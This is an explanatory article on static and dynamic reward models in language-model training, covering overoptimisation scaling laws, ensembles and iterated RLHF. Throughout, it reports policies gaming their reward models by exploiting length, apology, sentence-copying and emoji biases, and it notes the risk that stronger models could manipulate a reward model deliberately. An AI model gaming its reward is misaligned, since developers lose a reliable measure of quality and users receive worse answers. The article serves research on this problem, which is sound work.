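# Dynamic and static reward models in language model training

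## What a reward model does, and what can change in it

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers so that training can push the language model towards higher-scoring ones. Developers use one when they cannot write a simple rule for the quality they want, such as clarity in a summary or tact in a reply. A reward model is static if developers fit it once, freeze it and then train the language model against it, and dynamic if they revise it while the language model is changing.

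A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It produces an answer by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. The methods for improving those answers, and the terms used to describe them, come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to language models. The language model is the policy, which chooses actions. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the reward arrives when the answer is complete. Most developers instead treat the whole answer as a single action, so in practice the policy is a probability distribution over complete answers to a prompt.

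Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points to a larger departure from the textbook. In an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, the reward is part of the environment, and the designer of the learner cannot change it. A thermostat, for example, earns a point when the room is within two degrees of the target, and that rule stays fixed. With language models, the reward comes from a second trained model, which its developers can retrain.

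### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these judgments are often easier to collect than answers written by experts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard method, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and reused for ChatGPT. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that hired labellers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, they trained the policy against that reward model on 31,000 prompts without human labels. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest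 resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3.

Turning rankings into scores takes a statistical model of contests, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each competitor a hidden strength and sets the probability that one beats another to its share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

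The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.6 gives about 65%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

The reward model itself is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number in place of a next token. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the answer the labeller preferred and y⁻ for the one the labeller rejected. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make this quantity, averaged over all the comparisons, as small as possible:

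loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.44 if the preferred answer is ahead by 0.6 and rises to 1.04 if it is behind by 0.6. Each training step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability the model currently gives to the other answer being preferred, so pairs in the wrong order change the parameters most.

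The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would not change any predicted preference. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their scale so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero. A score of 0.8 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a higher average score after developers replace the reward model is no evidence that the policy has improved.

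The scores are also only as good as the comparisons used for training. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of held-out labellers with 69.6% accuracy. These results are respectable given how often the labellers disagreed. But most of the comparisons involved answers from the policy before reinforcement learning, and the policy soon writes different kinds of answers as it trains. The growing gap between the answers a reward model learned from and the answers it has to score is called distribution shift, and it is the most common reason given for revising the reward.

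*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models that output only a number from generative reward models, which are language models that grade an answer in words. Generative reward models are usually called judges. Developers often give a judge a rubric, which is a list of written criteria with weights. For example, a rubric might award two points if the reply names the correct drug and one if it mentions side effects.

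### The objective and the policy that maximises it

A policy trained for reward alone could drift towards odd answers that happen to score well. The usual objective therefore charges for movement:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, and the average is over prompts and the policy's own answers. The reference model π₀ is a fixed copy of the policy, normally from just before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to π₀'s, measured in nats, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number β sets the penalty per nat. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

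This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, let Z(x) be the sum, over all possible answers, of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and define a distribution

π_opt(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that the objective for that prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best policy. Under π_opt, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

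Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, A, B, C and D, with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and the reference model gives each a probability of 25%. With β at 1, the optimal policy gives them about 18%, 24%, 24% and 33%, and its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.02 nats. With β at 0.1, it gives D about 91%, B and C 4.5% each, and A almost nothing, and the divergence is 1.0 nat. A real model has far too many possible answers to compute Z(x), so training approaches the optimum in small steps.

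The derivation treats the scores as given. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly assumes that the reward model and the reference model stay fixed and only the policy varies. Under a static reward model, there is one target policy for a given β and reference model, and training moves the policy towards it throughout. Revising the reward model can move the target. If a new version swapped the scores of A and D, the optimum at β = 0.1 would put 91% on A, and further training would have to undo the earlier shift towards D. A revision that added 0.3 to all four scores would change nothing, because the extra factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Rafailov and colleagues prove the same for any shift that depends only on the prompt. A revision therefore moves the target only if it changes the score differences between answers to the same prompt.

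The formula also does not account for why an answer scored well. If D scored 0.8 because it was long and confident, the optimal policy produces long, confident answers. Optimising harder for a flawed score can raise the score while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

### Three routes from scores to a changed policy

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a reinforcement-learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical language models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in the paper's own training runs, and the reward model scores them. GRPO then converts each score into an advantage, a measure of how much better the answer did than its neighbours:

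advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four example scores have a mean of 0.5, so they deviate from it by −0.3, 0, 0 and 0.3. The average squared deviation is 0.045, and its square root is 0.212. Dividing each deviation by 0.212 gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. (Some software divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, which is also common and gives ±1.22.) Every token in D receives a weight of 1.41 and becomes more probable, while every token in A receives −1.41 and becomes less probable. Tokens in B and C receive a weight of 0, which does not directly change their probabilities. A cap limits how much credit the method gives for moving a token's probability far within one batch, and the KL penalty enters the calculation separately.

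Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. If the four answers had scored 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the advantages would have been the same −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, though a difference of 0.01 may be little more than noise in the reward model. Lambert discusses the resulting bias towards prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and a variant that drops the division. When all four answers score the same, every deviation is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the policy's update on that prompt.

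A second reason to change the reward is that even a correct rubric becomes useless once every answer satisfies it. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) revises the rubric when this saturation persists. It pauses policy training, trains a rubric-writing model to produce criteria that again separate good answers from bad ones, and resumes policy training when the rubrics stop improving.

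Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only a pair of answers. A developer would typically take the best and worst of the four, D and A, and train the policy to make D more probable relative to A. DPO uses the policy's own probabilities where other methods use a separate reward model. The update does not use B or C, and it uses the scores only to rank D above A, so scores of 0.51 and 0.49 for the same two answers would have produced an identical update. DPO does not require numerical scores at all, since Rafailov and colleagues designed it for a static collection of human comparisons.

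In a self-improvement loop, the same model writes the responses and grades them. It writes A, B, C and D, then, under a different prompt, grades them 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The developer trains the model using these grades, perhaps with D and A as a DPO pair, and starts the next round with the updated model. Zhong and colleagues describe several systems that repeatedly train a model on preference pairs and judgments it generated itself. The reward changes whether or not anybody meant to revise it, because each round of training alters the network that will grade the next round.

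This is in tension with the mathematics of policy updates. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training language models to act as judges, states that the standard update formula assumes a reward that does not depend on the policy's parameters. A loop can satisfy this assumption within a round by treating the grades as fixed numbers, but across rounds the grades do depend on those parameters. Suppose the model grades confident answers too generously. Its pairs will then favour confidence, training on them may strengthen the bias, and the model will carry any stronger bias into grading the next batch. Only an outside check, meaning a source of correctness that the loop cannot alter, can be relied on to interrupt this: human labels, a program that compares a final answer with the known solution, or a frozen model.

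### Static and dynamic

Whether a reward model is static or dynamic depends on which part of the system changes between training stages.

| What changes | In the four-answer example | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The answers | The current policy writes four new answers and the old reward model scores them | Static |
| The reward model's parameters | Developers refit it to new comparisons, and D's score drops from 0.8 to 0.4 | Dynamic |
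| The criteria | The rubric gains an item on factual accuracy, which D fails | Dynamic |
| The weights or the scoring rule | The accuracy item rises from one point to five, or a pass mark replaces the points total | Dynamic |

The first row causes the most confusion. GRPO samples new answers from the current policy throughout training, so the scores from a frozen reward model change constantly even though the model itself does not. Fresh answers can be valuable even when the reward stays the same. One *DeepSeekMath* experiment trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One version drew the solutions from the starting model and the other from the current model, and both used the same test, whether the answer was correct. The two performed alike early on, but the version with fresh solutions did much better later. A study that refreshes both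 the answers and the reward, and compares the result with a system that refreshes neither, therefore cannot show which change caused an improvement.

A reward model can be static even if it scores answers differently depending on the prompt. Zhong and colleagues mention a reward model with a gating layer, a component that sets how much each of several objectives counts for a given task. It might weigh correctness heavily for a programming question and tone heavily for a letter of condolence. The model itself doesn't change between prompts, so the same prompt and answer would get the same score a month later. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) defines a reward as dynamic when training revises the parameters of the reward rule, and as static when a fixed rule is applied to changing inputs. By this test, rubrics tailored to each prompt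 are static if they are written before training begins, however elaborate they are.

Bahrpeyma uses "dynamic reward shaping" more narrowly, to mean revising a bonus that is added to a permanent task reward. For some of these bonuses, theorems guarantee that the best policy stays the best. Retraining a reward model on new preferences falls under "dynamic reward replacement", since the learned score replaces the task reward entirely. The theorems do not cover replacement, and Bahrpeyma lists repeated retraining on human preferences among the methods with no such guarantee, so the case for revising a language model's reward has to rest on experiments.

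A system can also be dynamic in one part and static in another. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, the model that writes the rubrics learns during training, so the criteria change, but the judge that applies them stays frozen. *EvoRubrics* (2026) links the policy and the rubric writer more closely by making them two small sets of add-on parameters on one shared model, and it updates both within every training step.

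When a reward model changes varies as much as what changes in it. The InstructGPT paper notes that developers can repeatedly collect comparisons, refit the reward model and retrain the policy, although only some of its own comparisons came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Update schedules range widely, from these slow rounds to the step-by-step updates of *EvoRubrics*. Between updates, the policy trains against a static reward.

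### What a fair comparison needs

Throughout the cases, we ask whether revising the reward works better than leaving it fixed when everything else is equal, and what keeps the revisions correct.

In a fair comparison of static and dynamic reward models, the two systems should start from the same policy, train on the same prompts for the same number of steps, sample equally fresh answers, and be judged by an evaluator that neither trained against. *DeepSeekMath* contains an early test of a revised reward that does not isolate the reward model's effect in this way. The researchers thought the old reward model "may not be sufficient to supervise the current policy model", so they retrained it on the policy's latest answers, mixing in 10% of older data so that it would not forget what it had learned. Performance on two mathematics benchmarks rose, most of all in the first of two rounds. But each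 round also added more training and replaced the reference model with the current policy, which resets the KL penalty to zero and allows the policy to move further from its starting point. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new reward model.

A frozen reward model also doesn't have to become less accurate as the policy's answers change. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports training against a frozen critic, a model that estimates whether an answer will turn out correct. Over 310 steps, the critic's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones showed no significant trend. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it changed by at most 0.006 per hundred steps. This was measured only in runs the paper counts as healthy, so the ranking may behave differently in runs that go wrong. When the researchers gave the policy the critic's score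 as a continuous number, the policy reached 29.2% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 25.0% for a policy trained with full access to correct answers. Every run of this type then declined as training exploited the score's remaining length bias. The decline came from the form in which the policy received the score, which a developer could change without retraining the critic.

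The second question is harder to settle by measurement, because the score being revised cannot be used to test itself. An outside check can test it, but usually covers only part of the reward. For example, a program that compares final answers with a key can catch a judge that accepts wrong answers, but it cannot assess whether an explanation is clear. A frozen judge applies any criterion it is given the same way throughout training, including one that rewards the wrong thing.

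## A reward model trained once: the 2022 overoptimisation experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how the quality of a policy's answers changes as the policy trains harder against a frozen reward model. Quality rose at first and then fell, while the frozen model's scores kept rising. They fitted short formulas to this rise and fall. Their language models are small by the standards of 2026, but newer studies of overoptimisation still copy their experimental design.

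### A stand-in for human judgment

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The policy generated pairs of answers, and the researchers marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and used the gold model only to measure the result.

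The researchers optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The policy's parameters stay the same, but the selected answers follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. The second method was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. The researchers left out the KL penalty in all but one set of runs.

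One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 answers, the proxy's top answer was a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000, the top answer was a description of a pothole, which the proxy scored at 0.95 and the gold model at 0.55, higher than its score for the sponge. The gold model is itself a fallible reward model, and Gao and colleagues name the gap between its labels and what people want as the main limitation of their study.

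### Two curves and their peaks

Gold scores for a single prompt jump about like this, but their average over many prompts followed a smooth curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R(d) the average gain in gold score, measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The fitted formulas are:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

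The researchers estimated α and β from the data, separately for each method and proxy. Broadly, a larger α means faster improvement and a larger β means an earlier, lower peak. (This β has nothing to do with the β that sets the KL penalty in the training objective.)

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain is 0.9 at d = 1, 2.1 at d = 3, and 2.5 at the peak, d = 5. It falls back to 2.1 at d = 7 and to zero at d = 10, where the selected answers are on average no better than the starting policy's. These round numbers show only the curve's shape. At d = 5 the KL divergence is 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

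For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β − β log d. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5 and falls to zero at d = 12.2. The researchers acknowledge that the formula cannot hold for very small values of d, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the logarithm is not firmly established.

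Gao and colleagues explain the fall by distinguishing two kinds of error. The first is independent random noise added to the gold score, so selecting for high proxy scores selects partly for noise. If the noise and the gold score are both normally distributed, the share of any proxy gain that is real equals the gold variance divided by the total variance. For example, if the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, each extra proxy point brings 0.75 of a gold point. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. A fall requires the second kind of error, which gets worse as the answers change. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, for instance, the proxy may reward length well beyond the point where it helps. The researchers attribute most of the β term to the second kind, though they did not test that reading separately. They also warn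 that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Why a frozen reward model goes stale

A frozen reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change during training, a problem known as distribution shift. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Such a flaw does little harm while apologies are rare, but once the policy learns to exploit it, a frozen model will keep rewarding every apology.

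Testing a reward model before using it to train a policy may not reveal which of its flaws matter. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest ones trained to compare summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the researchers optimised a policy against one model, the other models' scores for the policy's answers increasingly diverged from that model's scores, because the comparisons used to train them had left the scores for unfamiliar answers largely undetermined.

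Even with unlimited data, a reward model's scores can depend on which policy wrote the answers it was trained on. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove this for any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce exactly. Suppose that readers prefer terse replies to detailed ones, detailed to friendly ones and friendly to terse ones, each two times out of three. A group can have such circular preferences even if each member's own ranking is consistent. If the policy writes almost nothing but friendly replies, the other two styles are compared mostly with friendly ones. Detailed replies win two thirds of these comparisons and terse replies one third, so the fitted model scores detailed replies 1.4 points above terse ones. If the policy later writes mostly detailed replies and the readers' preferences stay the same, terse replies win two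 thirds of their comparisons with detailed ones, and a newly fitted model scores terse replies 0.7 points higher. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers must relearn the reward in each round, and they propose instead a model that compares two answers directly. The theorem does not show how large the effect is for real preferences.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much the source of the comparisons matters. They trained one reward model on other language models' answers and another on answers from the policy they were about to train. The first ranked 76.2% of pairs correctly when the answers came from other models, but only 58.7% when they came from the policy. The second ranked 63.0% and 66.0% correctly, respectively. Reward models that were accurate only on other models' answers were poor guides for training and tended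 to cause reward hacking.

Razin and colleagues also show that an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. Accuracy measures how often a reward model puts a pair of answers in the right order, not the gaps between their scores, and policy updates depend on those gaps. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to write, the updates are tiny. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of those scores raised to the power −1/3. Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 have 900 times the variance of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, so this minimum time is almost ten times longer for the second set, although both sets rank the answers identically. The bound applies to updates that use the raw scores, which GRPO rescales.

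In their main experiment, the researchers took an existing reward model as the true reward and shrank the gaps between its scores without changing their ranking. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained against this compressed but perfectly accurate reward improved much more slowly than policies trained against reward models with on-policy accuracies of around 60% to 66%. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training the advantage can reverse, because the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may decline.

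The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model for one starting policy can train another very slowly. They did not follow a single policy over time, but training changes which answers are likely, so a frozen reward model that gave the early answers clearly different scores may give the later ones nearly the same score.

### The case for keeping the reward fixed

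A frozen reward model scores every checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) on the same scale. Retraining can shift that scale, because training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores and leaves the zero point arbitrary. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the training loss to fix the zero point before they could combine several reward models. Gao and colleagues recentred each of their reward models so that the starting policy's average score was zero. Developers who retrain a reward model need a similar correction before they can compare old scores with new ones.

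A fixed target also makes training more predictable. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate the largest possible gain in reward for a given KL divergence before any training, using only the starting policy's answers and their scores. The estimate lets a developer tell whether a small gain is due to a weak training method or to a reward that leaves little room for improvement, but a revised reward would need a new estimate. In their tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n sampling came close to the limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it.

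Developers can also audit a frozen model once. If they find that it scores apologies too highly, that finding holds for the rest of the run, because the policy cannot corrupt the model. This is a strong argument for freezing when the alternative is a reward model that changes with the policy. But an audit covers only the answers that somebody thought to test, and Eisenstein's 25 reward models would all have passed the same accuracy check.

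The last advantage of a static reward model is that it avoids the work of retraining, which takes new answers, new labels and new tests. Developers commonly make only a few passes through the prompts, and a short training run may end before the reward model goes stale. The frozen critic in *Unlocking the Critic*, for example, showed no significant decline. Measuring how much updates help in longer runs requires a direct comparison, such as the one with a frozen baseline in the experiments on Cooper, a method that updates the reward model at every training step.

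### Fixes that leave the model frozen

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. The policy settled sooner, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The penalty does limit the damage from scoring errors. Under the optimal policy, overrating an answer by 0.3 multiplies its likelihood relative to the others by 1.35 when the penalty weight is 1, and by 20 when it is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the loss from training on a flawed reward grows exponentially as errors grow or the penalty weakens. But a strong penalty also limits how much the policy improves where the reward is right.

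Early stopping needs a signal other than the reward model's score, which keeps rising after actual performance peaks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, discusses indicators for when to stop a run. It recommends combining limits on how far the policy moves with changes to the reward, because optimising less does not fix an unreliable reward.

With a larger proxy reward model, the gold score peaks higher and at a larger d. In Gao's reinforcement-learning runs, α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, and β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. In the illustration above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raise it from 1.8 to 3.1. A larger policy hardly affected where the gold score peaked, though the researchers tried only two policy sizes.

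Ensembles combine several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried scoring answers by the average, by the lowest score, and by the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose one model scores an answer at 3 and the other four score it at 0. The average is 0.6, which beats an answer that all five score at 0.5. The lowest score is 0, and the variance rule with a multiplier of 0.5 gives −0.12, so both of these rules favour the second answer. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30%, or 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. With PPO, the lowest-score and variance rules still needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation.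 A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

Coste used labels from a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead and found that ensembles helped but did not stop reward hacking, because the members shared some mistakes. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Ensembles did better when the researchers had pretrained each member separately, which takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less compute, such as several output layers on one shared network, but sharing a network loses much of the diversity that separate pretraining provides. This fits a proof by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that the average of many reward models approaches the true reward only if their errors are unbiased. In *Reinforcement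 Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against a group of evaluators eventually lost accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the group's reward continued to rise.

Developers can instead try to remove a known bias before freezing the model. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) rewrote preferred answers to remove surface features such as formatting and wordiness while keeping the content. If the rewrite sharply changed the reward model's preference, they gave that comparison less weight. These comparison weights changed throughout training, but the finished reward model is static. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test in which the worse answer often has the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing would score 50%, so much of the bias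 remained. The researchers did not train a policy against either model.

More comparisons also help, with diminishing returns. Gao's proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and training on the same 2,000 four times made no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that pattern, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 helps slightly less than going from 1,000 to 2,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, but the square root fitted better for the larger ones.

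Their theory also relates the amount of data to how far the policy should move. If there are M comparisons and a fraction p of the answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain stops growing once the KL divergence passes about log(1 + 2pM). If every answer were relevant, that limit would be about 10 nats for 10,000 comparisons and only about 12 for 100,000. Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern by selecting and reweighting answers, without training a policy. The theorem also assumes that whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about which answers were good. Comparisons collected from a policy that has already improved break that assumption, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

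## Reward models retrained in rounds on new comparisons

The oldest way to keep a reward model up to date is to retrain it on new human comparisons. Developers sample answers from the latest policy, ask people to compare them, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, optimise a policy against it, and repeat the cycle. Researchers call this iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF). A policy can still overoptimise the reward model within a round, but developers hope that each new batch of comparisons will cover the answers with which the last policy exploited the reward model.

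### From simulated robots to chat assistants

The practice of retraining reward models on new comparisons is older than chat assistants. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of their behaviour. In one variant, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. This variant did poorly because the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could produce bizarre behaviour. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

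Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). After fitting the first reward model, they retrained it 19 times during a run of two million sampled answers, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. This helped with summaries of Reddit posts, where labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time over one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's answers. It made little difference for continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, which took only 5,000 comparisons to learn.

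In the same experiments, the summarising policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If labellers reward the wrong thing, retraining the reward model on their new comparisons cannot fix the problem, because those comparisons contain the same mistake.

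*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic researchers updated the reward model and policy behind a 52-billion-parameter assistant about once a week for five weeks, retraining both from scratch each time. They did this because they had too little data on high-scoring answers. They had split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two. The two models gave similar scores to the policy's answers until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. A policy trained to score highly would write more of the answers on which the reward models were unreliable, and crowdworkers could then compare them.

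Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained with the weekly data, but its training also used about 20% more comparisons and better settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with two reward models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first used only answers from the starting model. The second used equal shares from three sources: the starting model, the same model with an early reward model picking the best of several answers (usually 16), and policies trained with reinforcement learning. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on all three sources.

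This is good evidence that comparing better answers produces a better reward model. The experiment doesn't test replacing the reward model partway through training, because each policy trained against a single frozen one throughout. The researchers also think their crowdworkers probably improved over the project, which would favour the later comparisons.

Better answers were also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of the crowdworkers' choices between the starting model's answers, 70% between the best-of-several answers, and 67% between answers from trained policies. Its scores also overestimated how strongly crowdworkers would prefer later checkpoints. Much of that gap arose because the policy was trained to add one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas crowdworkers talked with the tested models throughout. Bai and colleagues also worried that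 reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which would make the comparisons less informative, so they collected answers from several checkpoints at once.

Meta also collected comparisons weekly for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. It gathered 1.4 million comparisons and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before each round, Meta collected comparisons of answers from the latest versions because, its researchers wrote, a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" as the chat model's answers change, a problem called distribution shift.

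Meta's own reward models scored the chat model above ChatGPT from the third version on. With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version's lead was smaller, though it still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters, who used a different set of prompts, found the two about equal, with the largest model winning 36% of comparisons and tying 31.5%. Meta also checked its reward models against a more general one trained on public data, saw no divergence, and suggested that the regular updates might be helping to prevent it. However, Meta had no version trained against a frozen reward model for comparison, and the amount of data, the prompts and eventually the training algorithm also changed between versions.

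The researchers trained the third version only on the best answers sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. From then on, they included top answers from all earlier versions. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

### How quickly a product's reward model goes out of date

A more recent Meta project measured how well old reward models predict new comparisons. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays fictional characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. The aim was to make people use it more. The team added new comparisons in batches and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far. Annotators chose between replies in recorded conversations, and the table shows the percentage of their choices that each reward model predicted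 correctly.

| Newest batch in the reward model's training data | September 2024 test | October test | November test | December test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Every reward model was much less accurate on batches collected after its training data, and retraining restored accuracy without harming performance on older batches. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, the September reward model's accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to about 50% on the next two, no better than guessing.

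The September model's accuracy fell 15 points within a month, then almost no further by December. If slow drift in the policy were the main cause, accuracy should have kept falling. Nie and colleagues observe that each batch seems to contain its own distinct preferences, which could come from differences in users, characters or annotators as well as from changes in the policy. The table strongly supports retraining in this product, but it cannot show how much of the loss came from the policy.

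Retraining did not prevent overoptimisation within a round. The reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored it higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long randomised test on real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The team then aimed to keep later versions' win rates below 65% and treated disagreement between the two reward models as a warning.

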